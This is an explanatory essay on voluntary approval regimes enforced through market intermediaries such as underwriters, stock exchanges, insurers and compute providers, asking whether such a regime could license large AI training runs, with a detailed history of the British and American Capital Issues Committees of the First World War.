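# Voluntary approval regimes enforced through market intermediaries, and whether they could license large AI training runs

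## What is a voluntary approval regime, and what does a chokepoint add?

In a voluntary approval regime, firms submit their plans for approval to a body that has no legal power to require it. Governments have used such regimes to steer private business when they had no statute for doing so, and trade bodies have used them too. Firms usually comply because a third party whose service they need turns away anyone without approval. The method is relevant to artificial intelligence because the developers of the largest AI models depend on a few suppliers for chips and computing, and no federal statute in the United States requires them to get permission before they train a model.

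The *approval body* is the public or private organization that grants or withholds approval. The *applicant* is the firm whose conduct the approval body wants to influence. The *intermediary* is a business, such as a bank, a stock exchange, an insurer or a cloud company, that can refuse to provide a service the applicant needs.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell bonds to pay for a new factory. An approval body has announced a standard, for example that new building must serve some public need. The manufacturer sends in its plans, and the body approves them or objects. The bank that is to sell the bonds asks to see the approval before it starts work. Without approval, the manufacturer can legally change the plan, wait, or look for another bank. Britain and the United States controlled new stocks and bonds in roughly this way for part of the First World War. According to Curtiss (1918),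 in *The Capital Issues Committee of the Federal Reserve Board*, the British committee "acted as a law" even though there was none, but he was an interested witness. Markham (2016) describes compliance with the committee's voluntary American copy as widespread.

A manufacturer that expects the bank to ask about approval will apply beforehand, or will drop a plan it thinks the body would reject. Refusals can therefore be rare, and their number is a poor guide to an approval body's influence.

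A firm that means to go ahead compares two sets of costs. Call *A* the cost of seeking approval, which includes delay, disclosure and whatever changes the body asks for. Call *R* the extra cost of the best route round a refusal, for instance the higher interest that a less choosy bank would charge. Call *P* the expected legal penalty for going ahead without permission. On money alone, the firm applies if

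*A* < *R* + *P*.

Under a licensing statute *P* can be large, and the legislature can raise it. In a voluntary approval regime *P* is zero, so the approval body has only *R* to work with. (Firms also apply out of goodwill, or because they fear a statute later, and those motives can matter a good deal.)

The size of *R* depends on how many substitutes the firm can find. A *chokepoint* is a stage in a market controlled by so few intermediaries that their refusal is hard to get round. Suppose that each bank independently turns away unapproved bonds nine times in ten, and that a determined applicant tries every bank. With three banks, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9³, or about 73%. With thirty, it is about 4%, so the regime almost stops working even though each bank is just as cooperative. *Leakage*, the share of unapproved activity that goes ahead by another route, is about 27% with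 three banks and 96% with thirty.

The weak assumption in that calculation is that the banks decide independently. If a trade association holds all thirty to one rule, they will refuse together, so a well-organised industry can be as hard to get around as one with only a few firms.

### Licences, codes and laws that bind the supplier

An unapproved firm in a voluntary approval regime needs only to find a willing bank, whereas a firm that lacks a *licence*, meaning a permission required by law, would still be breaking the law with the bank's help. Modern American securities law works like a licence in this respect, although it formally requires registration. According to the entry *Securities and Exchange Commission* in an old edition of the US Government Manual, issuers, underwriters and dealers may not offer or sell securities to the public in interstate commerce until a registration statement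 is in effect, unless an exemption applies. A company that sells without either has broken the law, and so has the bank that helped it.

The other extreme is a code that nobody enforces, such as the accord on AI that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. Both *R* and *P* are close to zero. Nvidia's signature is notable because the other signatories' industry runs on its chips. If Nvidia had also promised to sell only to developers that passed their audits, the accord would have resembled an approval regime with a chokepoint, but AP reports no such promise.

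A voluntary approval regime is easy to confuse with a law that requires the intermediary to check its customers. Airlines must verify who their passengers are and deny boarding in certain cases. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit flows of money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives both as precedents for AI. Customers experience such a law much as they would a voluntary approval regime, since in both cases a private company asks for documents and turns people away. But the airline and the bank face legal penalties if they don't check, so they have a reason to refuse even a customer they would like to keep.

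The chip trade already has a law of this kind. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop foreign customers from getting round limits on physical shipments by renting computing in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides computing above a set amount to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. To show that it had no such knowledge, the exporter is expected to hold records of the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who the centre's customers are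 and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before it proceeds (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

Heim and colleagues want the same legal footing for AI safety, with laws requiring cloud companies to keep records, verify customers and in some cases cut them off. Their work is good evidence of what cloud companies can do, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if no law required it.

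### Underwriters and exchanges

The word "underwriter" is used in two largely unrelated trades. MFSA's *Underwriting*, a glossary entry from Malta's financial regulator, defines both uses. In securities, underwriters guarantee that a share issue will raise a given sum by agreeing to buy whatever the public does not, and they charge a commission for this. In insurance, underwriters select risks and decide how much of each to accept and on what terms.

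A securities underwriter is normally an investment bank. It often buys the whole issue from the company to resell at once, as the law firm Orrick's glossary describes (Orrick's *Underwriters*). The company gets its money on a known date, and the bank carries the risk that buyers do not turn up. The bank also knows who the buyers are, which most companies do not. A company that no underwriter will serve can still try to place its bonds privately or sell them directly, but it will probably raise less, more slowly, and without a guarantee.

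The effect of one firm's refusal depends on how the trade divides the work. According to an old handbook, *The work of the Stock Exchange*, the same firm or syndicate in America almost always both underwrote and issued a security, whereas in London one firm would frequently underwrite and another issue. An American bank that refused therefore withheld both the underwriting guarantee and the sales force. A company in London might need two firms to agree, so an approval body could put pressure on either one.

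A stock exchange controls a later stage, when a security is *listed*, or admitted to trading on the exchange. According to *Listing Standards*, a US government guide for investors, a company must meet minimum requirements on matters such as its market value, share price and number of shareholders. It must keep meeting similar requirements afterwards, or the exchange may remove its stock. For at least one of its markets, the New York Stock Exchange group requires a share price of $4 and between 400 and 800 public shareholders, but it also says the exchange has "broad discretion" over listing (NYSE's *Initial Listings*). That discretion gives an exchange room to ask for an approval that no statute mentions.

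Listing matters because investors pay more for shares they can easily resell. An unlisted company can still issue shares, and holders can still trade them. The SEC's *Listing Standards* (2024) mentions over-the-counter markets, where dealers trade securities that no exchange lists. So an exchange that refuses to list an unapproved company can make capital more expensive for it, but can't stop it from selling shares. The threat of refusal also has no effect on a small firm that never meant to list.

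An insurance underwriter accepts or rejects applications for cover. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Underwriting*, insurers are expected to set out in advance which classes of business they consider acceptable, borderline or prohibited. To support an approval body, an insurer would only have to move unapproved projects into the prohibited class.

An insurer's refusal to cover a firm has force because others require the firm to be insured. The insurer can't forbid the firm to put up a building or send out a ship, but a lender wants insurance on the building that secures its loan, and customers and landlords often require insurance in their contracts. The law also requires it for some activities, such as driving. A firm that no insurer will cover has to bear the risk with its own capital, which a very rich firm may be willing to do.

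### Large training runs and the companies that supply them

A *training run* is the complete process by which a developer turns data into a working AI model. The developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For a language model, the developer feeds in text split into tokens (words or parts of words), measures how badly the network predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

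Developers count the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The count measures an amount of work, while the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second; the two are easy to mix up. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The prediction takes about two of the six operations (one multiplication and one addition per parameter), and calculating the adjustments takes about four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The count is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before the run begins, and several AI rules use a FLOP threshold to identify the largest models.

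*Compute* means both this computing work and the hardware that does it. The hardware is mainly *AI accelerators*, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. A single accelerator with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, achieving 40% of that in practice, would need about 475 years for the run just described. Ten thousand of them, working together without further losses, would need about 17 days. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same chips for almost five years, so its developer would need many more. Heim and colleagues describe data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

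Data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent this hardware from a *compute provider*, a company that rents out accelerators, usually as a cloud service. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest. Other developers buy accelerators and run their own data centres, or form an exclusive partnership with one provider. The difference matters for any approval regime because a compute provider supplies its service hour by hour and can withdraw it in the middle of a run, whereas a chip vendor's best opportunity to refuse comes before delivery. After that, the developer can train one model after another on the same chips.

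American law leaves room for a voluntary approval regime because it does not impose a mandatory one. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary system for early government access to new models. The order says that the section creating this system does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Congress could still create such a requirement, but at the end of 2026 it had only proposals before it. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development by emergency order if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For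 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power to stop work already under way is quite different from a requirement to get approval before starting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's authors was rewriting it and might continue without her Republican partner. Several states have been passing their own AI laws, and lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override them, as AP notes.

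The question for AI is whether an approval body without statutory power could get compute providers or chip vendors to turn away developers that train large models without its approval. The concentration of the market should help, since the most advanced AI work takes place at, or in partnership with, a few very large cloud companies, and Nvidia leads the market for the chips. But some of those cloud companies also develop models. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs in its own data centres, it is the applicant, the compute provider and the chip designer, so no outside supplier of computing can refuse it. Heim and colleagues extended their proposed duties to in-house computing so that a developer could not avoid them by labelling its use internal. A statute can impose that duty, but a voluntary regime would have to rely on the company to refuse its own request, or find some other supplier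 that the company cannot do without.

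## Why would an intermediary enforce a rule that no law imposes on it?

An intermediary that turns away an unapproved applicant gives up a fee, and in a voluntary approval regime it faces no legal penalty for serving the applicant. Goodwill aside, it will refuse only if it expects to lose more than the fee by accepting. Most of the theory on the subject deals with intermediaries that the law does punish, so only part of it applies here.

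### Gatekeepers and their regulators

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers who answer for their clients' frauds are typical examples. He thought the law should compel gatekeeping only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes. In paraphrase:

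1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty would deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

The requirement of reliable prevention applies unchanged to a voluntary regime, but the requirement about private incentives has to be reversed. Kraakman treated weak incentives as a reason to add legal liability. A voluntary approval body can't impose liability, so it must find strong incentives already in place or create them some other way. Detection also has to cost less, because no law obliges the intermediary to pay for it.

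Gatekeeping is hard to justify even when the law backs it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that holding gatekeepers liable makes sense only where doing so, combined with the direct liability of individuals and firms, deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. Policy makers can rarely show that it does.

The cost of detection depends on what the gatekeeper has to do. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria; and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its behaviour. An underwriter that asks to see a letter of approval is a bouncer, and the check takes minutes. If the approval body instead asked the underwriter to judge whether a factory served a public need, it would have to act as a chaperone, which would cost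 much more and require skills it doesn't particularly have.

The political scientists Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017) give a broader model of the same arrangement in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*. They describe regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target, whereas most earlier work included only the regulator and the target. In a voluntary approval regime, these are the approval body, the intermediary and the applicant. The regulator brings in an intermediary because it lacks something the intermediary has, such as access to the target, expertise, independence or legitimacy. The regulator does not need legal power in this model. The Marine Stewardship Council, for example, cannot make binding rules for fisheries, but it sets a standard and independent auditors certify the fisheries that meet it. The regulator does not need a contract with the intermediary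 either, and may announce a rule and expect others to act on it.

The model is most useful here for identifying how the arrangement can fail. Besides the familiar case in which an industry captures its regulator, a target may capture the intermediary, an intermediary may capture the regulator, or the regulator may dominate an intermediary that was valuable because it was independent. A target is most likely to capture an intermediary when it pays the intermediary and can switch to another. In 2012, fire struck a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. Because of these risks, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Enriching the RIT Framework*, stress who selects intermediaries and how.

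By that test, underwriters and compute providers look like poor enforcers, since the applicant chooses and pays them. But their lapses are easier to catch than an auditor's. An auditor who wants to please a client can issue a false certificate, and outsiders may not find out until there is a fire. An underwriter that merely asks for someone else's approval can only ignore the fact that the approval is missing.

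### Motives for refusing

Fear of legislation is perhaps the most obvious motive. An industry may accept an informal rule to avoid a stricter and more permanent one, and Abbott and Levi-Faur observe that industries set up friendly associations that do just enough to keep stricter regulation away. But this motive is weaker for a single firm than for the industry. If underwriters prevent a statute by refusing to sell unapproved bonds, an underwriter that kept selling them benefits too. A trade association, or a firm with most of the market, has more reason to enforce the rule. The fear also fades if the legislature seems unable to pass anything.

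An intermediary may enforce the rule because it depends on the government for other favours, which officials can withhold from a single firm. A bank may want to sell government bonds or need permission for a merger, and a chip vendor may need export licences. Each has a reason to cooperate if it believes officials will remember who was helpful, even if it doesn't expect a new law. There are legal limits on how far officials may exploit this dependence.

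Reputation is harder to assess as a motive. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, an article on businesses that certify products to buyers, argues that contract alone should in many situations give certifiers adequate reason to screen accurately, though markets may fail. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, questions the general assumption that profit leads certifiers to provide accurate information. Even if that assumption is right, it applies only to qualities that buyers pay for. Bond investors want to know whether the issuer can repay them. Most have no financial reason to care whether its factory serves a public need, so an underwriter that ignores the approval body may keep an excellent reputation with investors.

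Dixit (2001), in *On Modes of Economic Governance*, modelled traders who are tempted to cheat one another and have no courts to enforce their contracts. He found conditions under which profit-seeking private intermediaries, by supplying information and enforcement, improve on having no governance, though they fall short of the social optimum. Enforcing rules without law can therefore be profitable. But the same difficulty arises here, because Dixit's traders benefit from protection against cheats, whereas an underwriter's customer in an approval regime gets nothing from being refused.

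Public expectations change during a war, and a bank may refuse to handle an unapproved deal out of patriotism or to avoid seeming unpatriotic. Either motive can work even where officials would never discover the deal, but neither is likely to outlast the emergency.

Some intermediaries welcome a rule because it protects them from competitors. A cautious underwriter that turns away doubtful issuers loses them to less cautious firms, and a rule that everyone follows lets it stay cautious without losing business. Others gain because the rule favours incumbents. An approval procedure with a fixed cost burdens a small newcomer more than an established company, and a bank with large loans to the established company may welcome that. Abbott and Levi-Faur give a similar example of inspection firms, which press for rules they can check from documents because site visits cost more. Intermediaries with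 these motives can be enthusiastic enforcers, but the rule they enforce may gradually change to suit their own interests.

An intermediary may also have a reason not to check at all, because checking can make it liable. Zittrain describes two American cases from the 1990s about defamatory material that subscribers had posted online. In the first, the court believed that the online service CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded, and treated it like a bookseller, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. In the second, the court held Prodigy, a rival that advertised itself as family-oriented and did screen messages, to the stricter standard for a newspaper publisher, so screening left Prodigy worse off in law. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision by statute, but any company asked to check its customers voluntarily will want to know whether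 doing so makes it liable for those it lets through.

### An underwriter's decision in figures

Suppose the main underwriters won't serve an issuer that lacks approval, and the issuer's best alternative, perhaps a private placement at a higher interest rate, costs $500,000 more. If the issuer's project would have left a surplus of $300,000 with a main underwriter, the alternative turns that into a loss of $200,000, so it drops the project. If the surplus would have been $900,000, the issuer uses the alternative and still makes $400,000.

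Refusal therefore acts as a $500,000 tax rather than a ban. That sum is the cost of getting round a refusal, called *R* in the previous section, so the issuer with the better project will spend up to that much to win approval. The issuer with the weaker project will spend at most $300,000, since any more would wipe out its surplus. The tax stops the least profitable projects, which are not necessarily the most harmful, so a very dangerous project would still go ahead if it were lucrative enough.

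All this assumes that the main underwriters refuse unapproved deals. Suppose an underwriter would earn $150,000 on such a deal but lose other business worth $1 million if the approval body took offence. It would refuse if it put the chance of that at 20%, an expected loss of $200,000, but accept if it put the chance at 10%, an expected loss of $100,000. The break-even point is 15%.

That chance depends on how often the approval body notices unapproved deals and how often it punishes those it notices. If it notices half of them and punishes 40% of those, the underwriter faces the 20% risk and refuses. If it notices only a quarter and still punishes 40% of those, the risk is 10% and the same underwriter accepts.

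Auditors and other financial gatekeepers seem to have weighed risks and benefits in this way in the 1990s. According to *Understanding Enron*, a law article on the collapse of the energy company, their expected liability for going along with managers' misbehaviour fell during the decade while the benefits of going along rose. Companies then managed their earnings more aggressively and had to correct their published accounts more often. The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because this was a single decade and much else changed in the stock market. These gatekeepers also faced some legal liability, whereas an underwriter in a voluntary regime faces none for ignoring the approval body.

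The example has so far held the underwriter's fee fixed, which favors the approval body. An issuer that would lose $500,000 by going elsewhere would pay a main underwriter extra to take the deal. At a 20% risk, any extra payment between $50,000 and $500,000 makes the deal worthwhile for both. To be sure the underwriter refuses, the approval body has to make the risk large enough to outweigh the usual fee plus the most the issuer would add.

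| | Weaker project | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus through a main underwriter | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Result through the best alternative | −$200,000 | $400,000 |
| Most the issuer would pay for approval, or as an extra fee | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Risk above which the underwriter refuses at the usual fee | 15% | 15% |
| Risk above which it refuses at any fee the issuer would pay | 45% | 65% |

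Real underwriters may be more cautious than this, particularly if a large extra fee would attract attention. But a threat that deters them at ordinary prices can fail when a customer wants the service badly enough to pay much more.

### When one underwriter breaks ranks

An issuer needs only one willing underwriter, so the firms that refuse may give up their fees without stopping the offering. Abbott and Levi-Faur make the same point about competing certifiers, since a firm seeking certification needs to capture only one of them.

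Joint refusal also increases what an underwriter can gain by breaking ranks. If several underwriters will take unapproved deals, competition keeps their fees near the usual level. If only one will, it can charge up to $500,000 extra for the better project and may take all the unapproved business in the market. Underwriters that refused on principle can then see that their refusal no longer prevents these deals, and those that refused out of prudence can see whether the defector is punished. If the approval body does not respond quickly, the others will probably lower their estimate of the risk, and some will start taking unapproved deals too.

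Concentration leaves fewer firms that might defect and gives each of them more to lose. Suppose that officials influence $30 million of other business across the whole market, and that an underwriter that takes an unapproved deal has a 10% risk of losing its share. If thirty underwriters divide that business equally, each has $1 million of it and expects to lose $100,000 by taking the deal, less than the $150,000 it would earn. If three underwriters divide the same $30 million, each has $10 million and expects to lose $1 million, more than the usual fee and the extra $500,000 combined.

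The drawback is that a firm with a third of the market has bargaining power. Officials who rely on it to sell government bonds may hesitate to punish it, and it may end up writing the rule because it understands the trade so much better than they do. Three underwriters can sustain a refusal that thirty could not, but they can also jointly decide not to enforce the rule.

Concentration also doesn't help if applicants can do without intermediaries. Zittrain describes this happening with file sharing. Courts and copyright owners could act against companies that ran central services, but newer software connected users directly, often leaving no central website or service to shut down. In his view, the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, a company that distributed such software, had no practical effect on the distribution and use of these programs.

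### Refusing too much

Fear of the approval body will also lead an intermediary to turn away clients it should serve. Kraakman included the costs to innocent third parties in his analysis, and the figures above show how they arise. Suppose that the weaker project is harmless but unusual, and the underwriter sees a 20% risk that the approval body will object afterwards. The underwriter refuses and loses its $150,000 fee, while the issuer loses its $300,000 surplus. The underwriter bears only a third of their combined $450,000 loss, so it refuses more readily than it would if it bore all of it. The $1 million that it was protecting would also have been a smaller loss to society than to the underwriter, since most of that business would presumably have gone to other banks.

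Courts have worried that a legal duty to turn away certain customers would lead intermediaries to refuse more people than the duty requires. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog at Reason, discusses *Castaneda v. Olsher*, in which a tenant of a mobile home park was injured in a gang shootout and sued the landlord for renting to gang members. The California Supreme Court declined to create a duty to turn gang members away because it expected that landlords who regularly faced liability would tend to deny rentals. A landlord can't easily tell who belongs to a gang, and leaving a home empty for a month costs less than a lawsuit.

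One remedy is to punish only careless acceptances. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, whom Zittrain cites, argued that strict liability (liability without fault) would make online gatekeepers too cautious. The bookseller's standard from the CompuServe case is milder because it requires some fault. An approval body without legal power could imitate it by promising not to penalize underwriters for honest mistakes. But an underwriter that is excused for what it didn't know has less reason to investigate, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance acknowledges that immunity for gatekeepers is difficult to calibrate.

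It is probably better for the intermediary to check only whether a project has been approved. An underwriter that just asks for a letter from the approval body doesn't need to guess which projects might cause offence, and applicants know where to complain. The approval body could also set a deadline after which silence counts as approval, give reasons for its objections, and allow appeals. This arrangement moves the problem of excessive caution to the approval body without solving it, because officials may also get more blame for approving a harmful project than for stopping a useful one.

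Intermediaries will probably be more cautious with small customers than with large ones. An underwriter that stands to lose $1 million will turn away a customer worth $20,000 if the risk of that loss is above 2%, but will keep a customer worth $800,000 until the risk reaches 80%. A regime can therefore refuse too many small applicants and too few large ones. If it is aimed at the largest projects, leniency toward large customers is the more serious problem.

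### Five conditions

Five conditions follow from Kraakman's analysis and the underwriter's calculation. Strength on one can sometimes make up for weakness on another. For example, if the approval body notices few unapproved deals, a larger threat may keep the expected loss high enough to deter intermediaries. But strength on the other conditions can't make up for a cheap substitute, because an applicant that has one can ignore even a unanimous refusal.

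1. *Concentration.* There must be so few intermediaries that all of them can plausibly refuse together, or else an association strong enough to hold a larger number to one rule.
2. *Visibility of the conduct.* The intermediary must be able to recognize unapproved activity cheaply and before it is complete. The approval body must be able to find out who served it.
3. *No cheap substitute.* Doing without the intermediary must cost the applicant more than seeking approval would. For a real ban it must cost more than the whole surplus of the project, which is a much harder test when the project is very profitable.
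4. *A credible threat behind the request.* Each intermediary must expect to lose something by serving an unapproved applicant, and the expected loss must exceed what that applicant would pay. A threat to the industry as a whole counts for less, because a single defector bears only a small part of it.
5. *An intermediary that does not compete with the applicant.* A competitor may refuse too eagerly, to hold back a rival, and applicants will be reluctant to show it their plans. If the intermediary carries out the same activity itself, it also has to refuse its own projects, and it loses their entire profit, not merely a fee, each time it does so.

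## How did Britain and the United States control new securities in the First World War before they had a licensing law?

The British Treasury won control over new securities by bargaining with the London Stock Exchange. The Exchange had closed at the end of July 1914 to save many of its member firms from insolvency. The firms owed about £81 million in short-term loans and earned very little while the Exchange was shut. Banks agreed not to call in the loans until a year after the war (Swinson, 2016, *Share Trading and the London Stock Exchange 1914-1945*). The government supported this arrangement on condition that the Exchange not reopen without its consent.

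The London Stock Exchange reopened on 4 January 1915 under temporary rules agreed with the Treasury. Its members could not deal in any security issued after that date unless the Treasury had approved the issue. Under tests the Treasury announced on 19 January, a British business had to show that its issue was in the national interest, and a business elsewhere in the empire had to show urgent necessity or special circumstances. Businesses outside the empire would get no approval. Issues that only renewed old debts were mostly exempt.

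The rule bound the Exchange's members by contract, not by statute, and a member who broke it faced expulsion. Companies and non-member brokers committed no offence by selling shares without approval.

### London's control in practice

The Capital Issues Committee examined applications on the Treasury's behalf. Its first secretary, Basil Blackett, described its work in a 1917 memorandum for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which appears in the House Committee on Ways and Means' *War Finance Corporation* (1918). The committee had five members, including a former Chancellor of the Exchequer and the governor of the Bank of England. Formally it only advised, but the Treasury accepted every recommendation. Blackett thought this useful in Parliament, because the Chancellor could answer the numerous complaints by pointing to the committee. According to an answer by the Treasury minister Stanley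 Baldwin in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Exchange's own committee received notice of every decision, so the Exchange could keep track of what its members were allowed to trade.

Applications soon arrived from companies that would never have sought a place on the Exchange, so being refused dealings there meant little to them. To discourage these companies from issuing securities without approval, the committee relied on banks and on brokers outside the Exchange, most of whom cooperated. By the end of June 1917 it had dealt with about 15,000 applications. Blackett, who had been the committee's secretary and so had reason to judge it favourably, conceded that some private and small public companies had gone ahead without approval, such as one formed to run a single cinema. But he claimed that "no new issue of the least importance" had done so.

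He also supplied a table of new issues in London. Excluding the British government's own loans, they totalled £196.5 million in 1913, £71.0 million in 1915, £31.4 million in 1916 and £8.7 million in the first half of 1917. The approval requirement can't explain the whole fall, because the government borrowed £554 million in 1916 alone, and many people who might have bought company shares were buying war loans. Nobody seems to have published how much the committee refused. When an MP asked in 1919 for a list of the issues approved in the previous year, Baldwin replied that the staff could not spare the time (Hansard (1919)).

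Some of the control did rest on law. Smaller local authorities legally needed a government board's consent to borrow, and in March 1915 the board announced that it would withhold consent for anything inessential. Large cities had borrowing powers under their own Acts of Parliament, so the Treasury had to persuade them. London County Council agreed to halt work on a new county hall, contracted at more than £1 million, once the building could safely be left unfinished. For building works in general, the Treasury first asked banks not to lend, and the Ministry of Munitions later made its permission compulsory for all but small projects. A company that raised money for a new factory without approval might therefore be unable to build it legally.

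### Ways round the London committee

Companies that the committee turned down, or that did not want to ask, had several other ways to raise money. Some borrowed from banks. Leyland Motors, which made lorries for the Royal Flying Corps, paid for new capacity with bank loans that it expected to replace with shares after the war. The financier Clarence Hatry had planned a public offering for a new insurance company, but the company instead bought control of a small insurer whose shares already traded on the Exchange. Others sold shares privately. Swinson reports that in November 1915 the *Financial Times* listed 88 companies, each formed to own a single ship, with a combined capital of about £2.5 million.

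These companies had an average capital of only about £28,000, so Blackett could honestly have thought each one unimportant. Together, they had more than four times the roughly £0.6 million that his table shows for all new issues by docks and shipping companies in 1915. The comparison is rough, because a company's stated capital may include more than new cash. But it suggests that, in a trade with high wartime profits and assets that were easy to divide among small companies, much of the new money bypassed the committee.

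Some intermediaries also defected. The stockbroking firm Sperling & Company gave up its membership of the Exchange in 1915, which freed it from the rule, and later specialised in shipbuilding companies. Firms that had stayed resented losing business. In September 1918 the Exchange sent the Treasury a memorandum, circulated by Hatry for Sperling, that offered shares in the Northumberland Shipbuilding Company. The Exchange complained that the public was learning that companies could ignore the Treasury as long as they avoided recognised stock exchanges.

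Accounts differ on how many exchanges enforced the rule. Blackett wrote that the other British exchanges had accepted it. Curtiss told his American audience the same in nearly identical words, so his account is not independent support. Swinson sees no sign that the Treasury tried to negotiate agreements with the provincial exchanges. The London Exchange's complaint referred to recognised exchanges in the plural, which slightly supports Blackett's account.

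The committee also lost goodwill by the way it worked. It published no criteria, gave applicants no reasons and refused to hear them in person. In 1915 it refused to let Barclays Bank take over another bank, though the deal was mainly an exchange of shares, then gave way on the merger after an outcry. Meanwhile, on the War Office's recommendation, it had approved a share issue by an aircraft company whose shareholders voted to wind the company up less than six months later. When Parliament asked in March 1918 why an association of merchants and brokers could not issue shares, the only answer was that the committee did not think the issue was in the public interest (Hansard (1918)). An MP complained in February 1919 that the committee sat once a week and put its questions by letter, so applicants sometimes waited weeks for an answer (Hansard (1919)).

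### The licence of February 1919

In 1916 the Treasury had asked whether it could replace the Exchange's rule with a regulation under the Defence of the Realm Act, Britain's emergency wartime law. According to Swinson, government lawyers thought this impracticable, because regulations under the Act had to relate closely to military needs. But Paul Warburg, vice governor of the Federal Reserve Board, told the House Committee on Ways and Means that the British could put the Act behind "anything they want to enforce". If bankers in London believed this too, it may have made them more likely to comply, even though the Treasury did not think it had this power.

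The Exchange's complaints of 1918 reopened the matter. Otto Niemeyer, a Treasury official, concluded that the department could not stop the offenders under its existing powers, and by then its lawyers read the Act more broadly. A week after the armistice, Bonar Law, the Chancellor, told Parliament that he could not yet relax the restrictions (Hansard (1918)). On 20 February 1919 Baldwin announced a regulation under the Act "prohibiting fresh issues, except under licence" (Hansard (1919)). He also promised a larger committee that would sit in panels of three and hear applicants in person before refusing them.

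The Treasury published the regulation, known as 30F, on 24 February. For the first time the control applied to every seller of new securities, whether or not he belonged to an exchange. The regulation also banned the resale of any security issued since January 1915 without Treasury approval. Banks had helped to discourage unapproved issues, but some had also accepted them as collateral for loans. Securities that nobody could sell were worthless as collateral, so these banks would have had to demand other collateral or repayment from their borrowers. The government dropped the resale ban within three days.

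A revised regulation followed in March, and attempts to control domestic issues stopped at once. The first domestic prospectus under the new arrangements appeared on 21 March. Control of overseas issues lapsed later in the year. Britain had therefore controlled new issues for more than four years through a contract between the Exchange and its members, and for about a month through a general licensing law.

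### An application in Washington

The United States copied London's system in early 1918. William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, had asked companies planning new securities to consult him first, and he received more inquiries than he could judge properly. On 11 January he asked the Federal Reserve Board to take over. The Board formed its own Capital Issues Committee from three of its members, with Warburg as chairman. The Board's *Statement for the Press* (1918) announced that the committee would follow the London model and rely on voluntary cooperation, "pending possible action by Congress".

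An applicant first checked whether its issue was large enough for the committee to review. The committee initially asked to see industrial and public utility issues of $500,000 or more, and state and city issues of $250,000 or more. On 23 February it lowered the state and city minimum to $100,000. It did not review notes and bonds that fell due in less than a year, and it left railroad securities to McAdoo, who was running the railroads for the government.

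Curtiss, who chaired the sub-committee for New England, explained how to apply. There was no set form. The applicant described the purpose of the issue, attached its latest balance sheet and said why the project could not wait until after the war. An applicant that claimed a war purpose also named government officials who could confirm it. The applicant sent one copy to the committee in Washington and the other to the sub-committee at the nearest of the twelve Federal Reserve Banks.

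The committee asked whether the offering would interfere with the government's own borrowing and whether the project was compatible with the public interest. It expressed no view on whether the security was a good investment. It was willing to let companies refinance debts that were falling due. New projects had to help the war or be essential to public health and welfare, and generally had to produce results within 1918.

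The committee also foresaw that a company might borrow from its bank, spend the money on an inessential project, and then ask to issue bonds to repay the loan. It therefore viewed requests to refinance bank debts from before 1 February 1918 favorably and investigated later debts more closely.

The committee in Washington usually decided clear cases at once and sent doubtful ones to the local sub-committee for a recommendation. A decision took about four days on average. The sub-committees had local knowledge partly because investment bankers sat on them. The five permanent members in Boston included partners or officers of Kidder, Peabody & Company and Merrill, Oldham & Company. Members stayed out of cases in which they had an interest, but investment banks, which might have defied the committee, were helping to run it.

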